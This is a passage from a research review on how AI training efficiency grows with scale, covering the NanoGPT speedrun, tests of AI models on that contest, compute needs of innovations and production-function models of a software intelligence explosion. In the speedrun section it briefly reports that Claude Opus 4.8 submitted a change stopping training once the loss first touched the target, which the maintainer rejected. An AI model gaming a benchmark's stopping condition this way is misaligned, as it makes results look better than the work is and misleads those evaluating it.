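The compute savings from different components overlap. For four components that changed after 2017, the separate results predict a combined 3.55-fold reduction in compute, but changing all four at once reduced compute only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing one component at a time therefore exaggerates each one's contribution.

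They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage together. At this small size, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

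### Two curves with different slopes

The size of the runs could explain much of the shortfall. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 20.5 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It is 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is lower, so switching from an LSTM to a Transformer saves a larger proportion of compute at larger scales.

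Suppose a developer gives the 2017-style Transformer ten times as much compute. The part of its loss above 1.9 shrinks by a factor of 10^0.089, or 1.23. To get the same reduction, an LSTM needs 10^(0.089 ÷ 0.067), or about 21 times as much compute. So each time the Transformer run grows tenfold, its saving over the LSTM roughly doubles. The published constants give these figures:

| Transformer run (FLOP) | LSTM run with the same loss (FLOP) | Saving |
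|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280-fold |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300-fold |

If nobody had invented anything after 2017, and developers had kept training the same Transformer with four times as much compute each year, its compute saving over the LSTM would have grown about 1.6-fold a year. A researcher would then have measured algorithmic progress of about 60% a year with the LSTM as the baseline, and none with the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which they assume always need half as much compute as ordinary Transformers. Efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to Transformers.

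### Where the 3,360-fold saving comes from

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, the paper introducing a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each.

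The older advice did little harm in small training runs, but the harm grew with the compute budget. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. The correction required no new code or hardware.

Gundlach and colleagues then add up the savings for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. They calculate each share on a logarithmic scale, so savings by the same factor get equal shares.

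| Change | Saving | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, divided by the 2020 advice | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the components tested above | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms could be only 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues credit Moore's law with a 32-fold gain over ten years, so someone training tiny models would have benefited more from better chips than from better algorithms.

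The total of 3,360 is uncertain. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put it at 6,930. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusions about the largest models rest on an extrapolation across at least five orders of magnitude. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Better settings might close part of the gap, as they did for SGD, which had looked much worse than newer optimizers.

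The estimate of how the saving divides among innovations is more robust than the estimate of its total. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing account for most of the saving in all of Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity tests. Their share may even understate how much of the saving depends on scale, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts models may also grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which it does, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's post about the same research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also thought that such comparisons often underrate mixture-of-experts models, because each design needs a different amount of text to perform best.

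### Sorting improvements by the compute they need

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already proposed dividing improvements into two classes in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Compute-independent improvements save a similar proportion of compute in small and large runs, while compute-dependent ones do little for small runs or make them worse, and become worthwhile only with more compute. Henry Josephson, a member of the team, presented the scheme in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter.

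They classify the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate from published translation results that it reduces the compute needed 20- to 50-fold. They also class mixture of experts as compute-dependent, with a 7- to 11-fold saving. The compute-independent improvements are smaller. Rotary encoding saves about 1.7-fold, as does layer normalisation, an early form of the normalisation in the first table. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, guesses that compute-dependent improvements make up perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

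His example of a compute-dependent improvement is multi-query attention. A Transformer has many attention heads, which track different relationships between tokens. In the original design, each head stores its own record of earlier tokens. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one record, which divides the memory needed for it by the number of heads. In 2019, this helped little because models were small and memory was rarely a problem. As models and texts grew, memory became a bottleneck, and several large models adopted the method.

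Sanderson and colleagues tested some of the improvements on two small versions of GPT-2. The figures below are savings relative to the unmodified model, so a number below 1 means the change made training less efficient. FlashAttention, in the last row, changes how a chip moves data during the attention calculation. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 but hardly changed the number of operations.

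| Change | Model with 50 million parameters | Model with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention went from harmful to nearly neutral when the model doubled in size, as the classification predicts, but it never became an advantage in training. Its main benefit comes when a finished model writes text. In the original 2019 tests, it cut the time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. The multi-query attention result therefore shows how a small experiment can make researchers overlook a useful method, but it is weak evidence that training efficiency grows with scale. The 0.93 is also odd, because the larger model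 finished with a slightly lower loss with multi-query attention than without it (3.535 against 3.542). By Sanderson and colleagues' own definition, the figure should then be at least 1.

The supposedly compute-independent improvements also changed with size, with their combined saving falling by almost half from the smaller model to the larger one. The set-up may explain the drop, since the runs stopped after 50,000 steps and fully training the larger model takes about 600,000. Two model sizes and unfinished runs are too little evidence to tell whether the decline would continue. The evidence that an improvement depends on compute is strongest for the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues tested over a much wider range of sizes.

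### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied the training data, which none of these experiments did. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The 2019 collection has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select text that should improve a model.

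Loss can't be used to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold, and six years of improvements in model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

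The 3.7-fold figure fits the earlier experiments fairly well. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the figure leaves out the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. It includes only the kind of small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues found.

However, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is ten million times smaller than one of 10²⁶, and Patel and Han expect the balance to differ in large models. A small model has little capacity, so it learns less well if much of its text is junk. A large one can learn from nearly all of its text, and strict filtering may leave so little that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than using more text of lower quality. Forethought mentions a study in which unfiltered text worked best, given enough compute. The 12-fold gain from data may therefore shrink as models grow.

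Newer data collections are also larger, an advantage that doesn't show up in runs this small. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs around 6 billion tokens, which the 2019 collection could supply. A run of 10²¹ FLOP needs around 58 billion, so it would have to go through that collection more than six times.

Testing at small scale probably underestimates the savings from better model recipes. Patel and Han point out that much of the work on model design made large runs possible by preventing calculations from becoming unstable or memory from running out. These problems are rare in runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, so solving them saves little compute at that scale.

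### If training runs had stopped growing

If chips and spending had been frozen years ago, some of the measured progress would not have happened. Developers limited to runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP would still have gained about 62-fold from the Transformer, by the fitted curves, but not the more than 1,000-fold it gives in larger runs. They would have gained almost nothing from the Chinchilla rebalancing.

Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the historical growth in compute. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

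A 155-fold gain over eight years is about 1.9-fold a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiment. The agreement is partly luck, because only Forethought's figure includes the Transformer and only Patel and Han's includes better data. Still, both are well below the usual estimate of threefold a year. At 1.9-fold a year, the gain over three years of frozen compute would be about 7-fold instead of 27-fold.

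That is a plausible low estimate for pretraining, but there are good reasons to expect more. A freeze today would hold the largest runs near their present size, far above 10¹⁸ FLOP. Developers would keep the full benefit of the scale-dependent methods they already use and could look for new ones that work at this size. Forethought adds that nobody knows how many such methods exist. Each increase in compute may make new kinds of improvement worthwhile, so past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to future progress at 10²⁶.

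Scale dependence also can't explain progress that happens while training runs stay the same size. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause. Anthropic's later disclosure about the size of its 2026 training runs supports the same conclusion. None of the experiments covers reinforcement learning, which drove much of this progress. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends strongly on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes. It has no measurements to confirm this.

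A cap on the size of training runs would also slow progress more than a threefold annual rate suggests. But if the cap were then lifted, developers could use more compute, and any scale-dependent methods that had looked unremarkable at the permitted size would save more compute than before.

### How much does a yearly measurement exaggerate?

The same issue affects predictions of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Forecasters often judge whether this could happen by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If growing compute inflated the efficiency growth rate, the forecast overstates the chance of an explosion.

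Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare their new methods with recent ones, not with LSTMs. In his invented example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3.

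Part of that saving may have appeared only because the run was larger. To exclude that part, the company should estimate how well the 2026 methods would do with the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the saving at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. In another of Davidson's examples, a method gives a 1.1-fold saving when researchers discover it and a 4-fold saving after runs have grown a thousandfold. An uncorrected comparison over that whole period would be badly misleading.

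Gundlach and colleagues' curves suggest that the numbers Davidson invented for his example are reasonable. The saving from the 2017-style Transformer over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 1.4 when a run triples in size, compared with 1.3 in his example. Few years bring a change as large as the Transformer, so the exaggeration in a typical year should be smaller. Even so, it compounds. Over three years, 3.3-fold annual progress comes to 37-fold, while 2.5-fold comes to 16-fold.

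The reply also depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the figures that would show whether the guess is right. The reply does not justify estimates that compare today's models with much older methods, or help researchers recognise a method that looks useless in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could keep such methods from being discovered.

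## The NanoGPT speedrun: one task on fixed hardware

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han compared training methods that were already public. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in May 2024, programmers look for new methods. They compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as they can, always on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Whoever beats the record publishes the code, and the next contestant usually starts from there.

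### The rules and the starting point

The model must reach a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on web text it has not trained on, from the public FineWeb collection. That makes it about as good as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The project's description from November 2024, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, adds two rules. The model may use at most 124 million parameters for any one token. Contestants may change the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update to its parameters, but may not otherwise change the supply of text.

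The contest started from a training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which processed 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, this took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is roughly a third of what eight such chips can do in that time, so perfect use of the chips would have made the program only about three times faster.

### How fast the record fell

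By April 2026 contestants had set 82 records, according to a July study by METR (2026). The time had fallen 33-fold, to 81 seconds, halving every four and a half months on average. But the pace was very uneven. In the table below, the times from 2025 onwards come from the list of records in Brunborg (2026), *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Speedup | Time to halve |
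|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 180 seconds | 15-fold | 2 months |
| January to July 2025 | 180 seconds | 178 seconds | almost none | |
| July 2025 to April 2026 | 178 seconds | 81 seconds | 2.2-fold | 8 months |
| April to October 2026 | 81 seconds | 40 seconds | 2-fold | 6 months |

Progress slowed sharply after the first eight months and never returned to its early pace for long. One record accounts for about three quarters of the apparent recovery in the last row, measured on a logarithmic scale. That record combined half a dozen changes and cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg reported a run of 6.7 seconds, a further sixfold speedup from a single idea.

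Jumps like these make it hard to state a yearly rate. From January 2025 to April 2026, training became 1.9 times faster per year. The rate rises to 2.4 times per year if the period extends to the 39.9-second record, and to 6.5 times with Brunborg's run included.

### What the contestants changed

The next table groups the records by the main change listed in their descriptions. The percentages are shares of the period's total gain on a logarithmic scale. They are rough because many records combine several changes.

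| Kind of change | May to November 2024 (45 to 7.2 minutes) | January 2025 to April 2026 (214 to 81 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3.3-fold (66%) | 1.6-fold (45%) |
| Optimizer and training schedule | 1.4-fold (19%) | 1.2-fold (14%) |
| Chip-level code and communication | 1.3-fold (13%) | 1.3-fold (29%) |
| Numerical precision | 1.05-fold (3%) | 1.1-fold (9%) |
| Data handling | none | 1.04-fold (3%) |

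Between the two periods the record fell from 7.2 to 3.6 minutes. About half of that gain came with FlexAttention, a newly released software library for fast attention calculations. If FlexAttention counts as chip-level code, architecture accounts for nearly half of the whole 33-fold speedup, chip-level code for a quarter and the optimizer for about a seventh. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one contestant's accounting for part of 2025, shows a similar split, with 19 seconds saved by machine-learning ideas and 9 by engineering.

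Data handling contributes so little because the rules fix the text, which Patel and Han were free to choose.

The best-known product of the contest is an optimizer called Muon, which set the third record. Most parameters sit in matrices, and the adjustment that an optimizer makes to a matrix is itself a matrix, which usually pushes hard in a few directions and only weakly in many others. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so the network also learns from the weak ones. It scales the adjustment X to a standard size and then repeats one calculation five times:

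X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 XXᵀX + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Each repetition turns a direction of strength s into one of strength 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Directions that start at 0.5 and 0.1 end at 0.77 and 0.71, so a fivefold difference almost disappears. This method needs only matrix multiplications, which chips do very fast, while the textbook way to equalise the strengths would be too slow. With Muon, the model learned as much from about two-thirds as much text, and training took less than 2% longer per token. The record fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. A later record saved another two minutes by dividing Muon's calculations among the eight chips.

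Lower precision helped cut the record time from 204 to 188.5 seconds. The network's last layer scores each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, which takes an unusually large matrix multiplication. Contestants switched this layer to 8-bit numbers and adjusted two other settings.

Chip-level records often come from reading and writing memory less. In one step, the network multiplies two matrices, sets the negative results to zero and squares the rest. A simple program writes the product to memory, then reads it back to do the zeroing and squaring. A contestant wrote code that does all of this before writing anything to memory, and the time fell from 109.2 to 106.9 seconds.

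Some of the largest late gains came from lookup tables. A record in early 2026 gave the network a table of learned values for pairs of neighbouring tokens, so it could look up what usually follows a pair instead of computing it. There are billions of possible pairs, so a formula assigns several of them to each row. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, and the change saved 5%. The 39.9-second record uses a table with 84.6 million rows. A table this large can still meet a limit on the parameters used per token, because each token uses only a few rows.

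Brunborg went further and used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Some validation passages, including lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, appear one to five times in that text. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, while the model with hints has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. However, most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases, not from famous books.

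### What one percent costs

In an earlier analysis, from April 2026, METR (2026) traced the sources of the ideas behind the first 77 records. Techniques contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Techniques that needed substantial adaptation added a factor of 3.0, and contestants' own inventions a factor of 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later ones were inventions. So the 15-fold speedup of the first eight months came mostly from catching up with what researchers elsewhere already knew.

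Improvements therefore became more expensive. In its July study, METR estimates that each 1% cut in training time cost about $200 of labour up to January 2025 and about $2,500 afterwards. The later figure is 16 hours of work at $150 an hour, rounded up. At that rate, halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% cuts, or about 1,100 hours and $170,000.

The 16-hour estimate rests on thin evidence. Two leading contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records, which together cut training time by 9.8%. An AI model then estimated the hours behind every record from the record's code and discussion. Its estimates for the six records were too low on average, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58. The result leaves out the work behind published papers and the about 500 hours one contestant spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas.

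The cost of each 1% improvement stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. This is surprising because the cost would normally rise as the easy ideas run out. METR doubts it would stay constant over a wider range. The contestants said good ideas were becoming harder to find, but they had also become better at looking for them.

### AI models enter the contest

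AI systems contributed to four of the records that METR classified in April 2026. Each came from a specialised research system working with a person, and all four were shallow or moderate improvements, much like most human records of the time. One system found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. In June, a system from the company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026).

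These successes don't show how many attempts failed or what they cost. METR therefore ran its own test, in which six models worked alone, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each had up to $10,000, five days and 32 H100s. The models tended to find some improvements early and few after that, whereas people made steady progress per dollar. METR defines a model's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the model and people would make equal progress. Above that budget, people would make more.

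When METR repeated the measurements to remove lucky timings, the gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, and their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% gain by people costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, but if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400.

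The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the changes but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One exception was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying where each step lost time. The maintainer rejected a change by Opus 4.8 that kept training until the loss first reached the target. METR's set-up partly caused the poor return because it encouraged the models to run too many experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have raised the best speedup by much.

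*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 19 existing records, with or without hints. Later models have done better on a related task, improving the optimizer on their own. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried this for up to eight days on eight H200 chips. This version counts training steps instead of seconds. The baseline takes 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. The table shows some of the models' results, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

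| Model | Best after 24 hours | Best overall | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 after a day. Its lead comes mostly from continuing to find improvements for more than a week, which the models in METR's test could not do. It reduced the number of steps by 17%, compared with 21% for people.

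That is much more than 1.5%, but the two tests are hard to compare. METR's models started from code that people had already improved 77 times, while the baseline here left a known gap to close. Fewer steps also doesn't necessarily mean less time, because a better optimizer may take longer per step. A model may also remember published solutions. METR found that Opus 4.8 could name several old speedrun records from memory, though none set after its starting point.

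None of the 18 models beat the human record. In a May 2026 experiment with about 10,000 training runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Fable 5's result suggests that this weakness is shrinking, though much of that result might come from tuning and combining alone.

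### How far the speedrun carries over

The contest comes closer to a chip freeze than any of the earlier cases, because people had to make progress on the same eight chips. But the headline rate, a 33-fold gain in 23 months or about sixfold a year, is misleading because most of the gain came from applying known methods to a program that lacked them. Developers of leading models would already have been using more of those methods.

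A longer period gives a fairer rate. One analysis cited by METR starts with the original GPT-2 in 2019 and puts the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. This speedup includes both better algorithms and better use of the chips. Measured by the number of operations alone, the gain is 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year in both this analysis and another. That is close to the rate for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, and below the usual estimate of threefold a year for language models.

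The model's small size is a more serious problem. Even the first program used less than a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and savings can grow or vanish with scale. Early results were encouraging. The contest's organisers used the version of 18 October 2024, which was about 3.5 times faster than the starting program, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test cost $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's program, so the saving was still 2.5-fold in a model twelve times as large.

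More of the speedrun's ideas have since been used in larger models. In January 2026, Karpathy described training a model better than the largest GPT-2 for about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI had spent (quoted in Willison, 2026). Many of his latest improvements came from the speedrun. The Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are hundreds of times larger than Karpathy's, use Muon.

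The later records are less promising because so many of them are tailored to the speedrun's one target. One tightened a limit to match the distribution of FineWeb's documents. Another ruled out impossible continuations during validation, which lowers the measured loss without the model learning anything. Brunborg's hints may well be useful elsewhere, but a sixfold saving seems very unlikely for a large model, which is trained on far more text and has already memorized many common phrases.

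Contestants also borrowed methods from outside the contest, many of them developed or tested by organisations with far more than eight chips. The table of token pairs, for example, draws on a design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If everyone had been limited to eight chips, some of these ideas would have come later or not at all. The main exception is Muon, which came out of the speedrun and an even smaller contest in image recognition.

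The two contestants whom METR interviewed had each used only $3,000 to $4,000 worth of compute over all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Testing an idea is cheap when a complete training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that developers of a leading model may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they can tell whether a new pretraining method works.

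## Whether better algorithms can be found without more chips

How far software would improve during a chip freeze depends on how much computing power researchers need to find better methods. The speedrun's contestants needed little, but they were training a tiny model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into inventing each of a set of methods that developers had used in large models.

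### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The study covers 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those the two models inherited from three earlier models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the training runs reported in the original paper. Barnett also recorded how many operations a second the researchers' hardware could do, because some methods need many chips at once but hardly any training. The last column below uses Barnett's figure of about 1,000 trillion operations a second for an H100.

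| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts the parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Cheaper normalisation | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the parameters, and the values used to adjust them, among chips | negligible | 50 |
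| FlashAttention (2022) | Moves less data during attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of an H100. In total, their experiments took about six times as many operations as the first speedrun program, and 2.5 million times fewer than a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a few training steps are enough to check that they work. FlashAttention also leaves the mathematics unchanged, and its inventors could have tested it with far fewer operations than they reported. The figures therefore measure what researchers used, which may be much more than they needed.

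Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fallen within various compute limits. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have excluded about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s, the hardware used in the speedrun. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

If losing half the innovations meant losing half the progress on a logarithmic scale, a threefold annual gain would shrink to 1.7-fold, and three years of research would give about a 5-fold gain instead of 27-fold. But the innovations are far from equally valuable. The Transformer, which contributed more than any other in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, could still have been developed under a cap of one H100. However, its advantage grows with scale, so researchers under a tight cap might have invented it without finding out how good it was.

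Algorithmic innovations have also come to require more compute. For those that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the hardware used to develop innovations grew 2.1-fold a year. Hardware price-performance rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. This may be because the easy ideas are running out, or because researchers with more chips run bigger experiments.

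Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, which may well outnumber the successes. If researchers tried ten ideas for every one that worked, and each used the same amount of compute, the true total would be ten times as high. The totals also leave out later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large model, everything that closed companies keep secret, and all of post-training.

A chip freeze at today's level would still be much looser than the caps in the study. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers each had the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, on average. A developer that kept half of those for research could run about 600 experiments at once, each of the size Barnett's trend predicts for 2028. A freeze would put hardly any single experiment out of reach, but it would limit how many experiments researchers could run. Whether that slows progress depends on how well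 more careful thought can replace more tests.

### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Forethought applies a standard one to AI research:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour by people or AI models. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The function has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which measures how strongly a company minimising its costs shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes.

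If ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. Take equal weights, ρ = −0.2 and a fixed stock of chips, so that K stays at 1:

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

L^(−0.2) is 1 divided by the fifth root of L, so 32 times as much labour reduces it to one half. The bracket is then 0.75, and progress is 4.2 times as fast as today. With 100,000 times as much labour, the bracket is 0.55 and progress is 20 times as fast as today. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the 0.5 from compute, and progress approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−5), or 32, times today's pace.

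The next table applies the formula to other values of ρ.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, ρ hardly matters, but in the last column, changing it from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to over a thousand. It will therefore be hard to tell from measurements of today's research teams how fast a vast number of AI researchers could make progress, because different values of ρ give similar results at the scales anyone can observe.

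The ceiling also depends on α, the weight of compute. With ρ at −0.2, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 6. Forethought calls α less important than ρ and fixes it at 0.5 throughout, but at this value of ρ it matters a good deal.

### How tight is the bottleneck?

Sceptics of runaway software progress argue that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Careful planning can save some of that compute, but once researchers have planned their experiments as well as possible, more thought can't save any more. As the easy ideas run out, each further improvement takes more experiments, so progress on a fixed stock of chips slows.

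Epoch AI quantified this argument in a post that Forethought quotes. A study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital such as machines and buildings, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour would speed it up at most sixfold. Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speedup somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

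Forethought doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula over the many orders of magnitude that AI labour might add. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. When eight AI researchers were surveyed, their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

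Companies substitute labour for capital more easily over decades than over a year, perhaps because they need to invent new ways of working first. AI systems that do research quickly might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

Another of Forethought's objections is that researchers' scarce input is experiments rather than compute itself. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability. Forethought also disputes the view that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if they were essential.

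This shows that researchers have often managed with smaller experiments, but not how small the experiments can become. The speedrun and the tests of old and new recipes both found methods whose value changed with scale. A freeze would help in one respect, though, because if the largest runs stopped growing when chips stopped improving, the number of large experiments a developer could run would stop falling.

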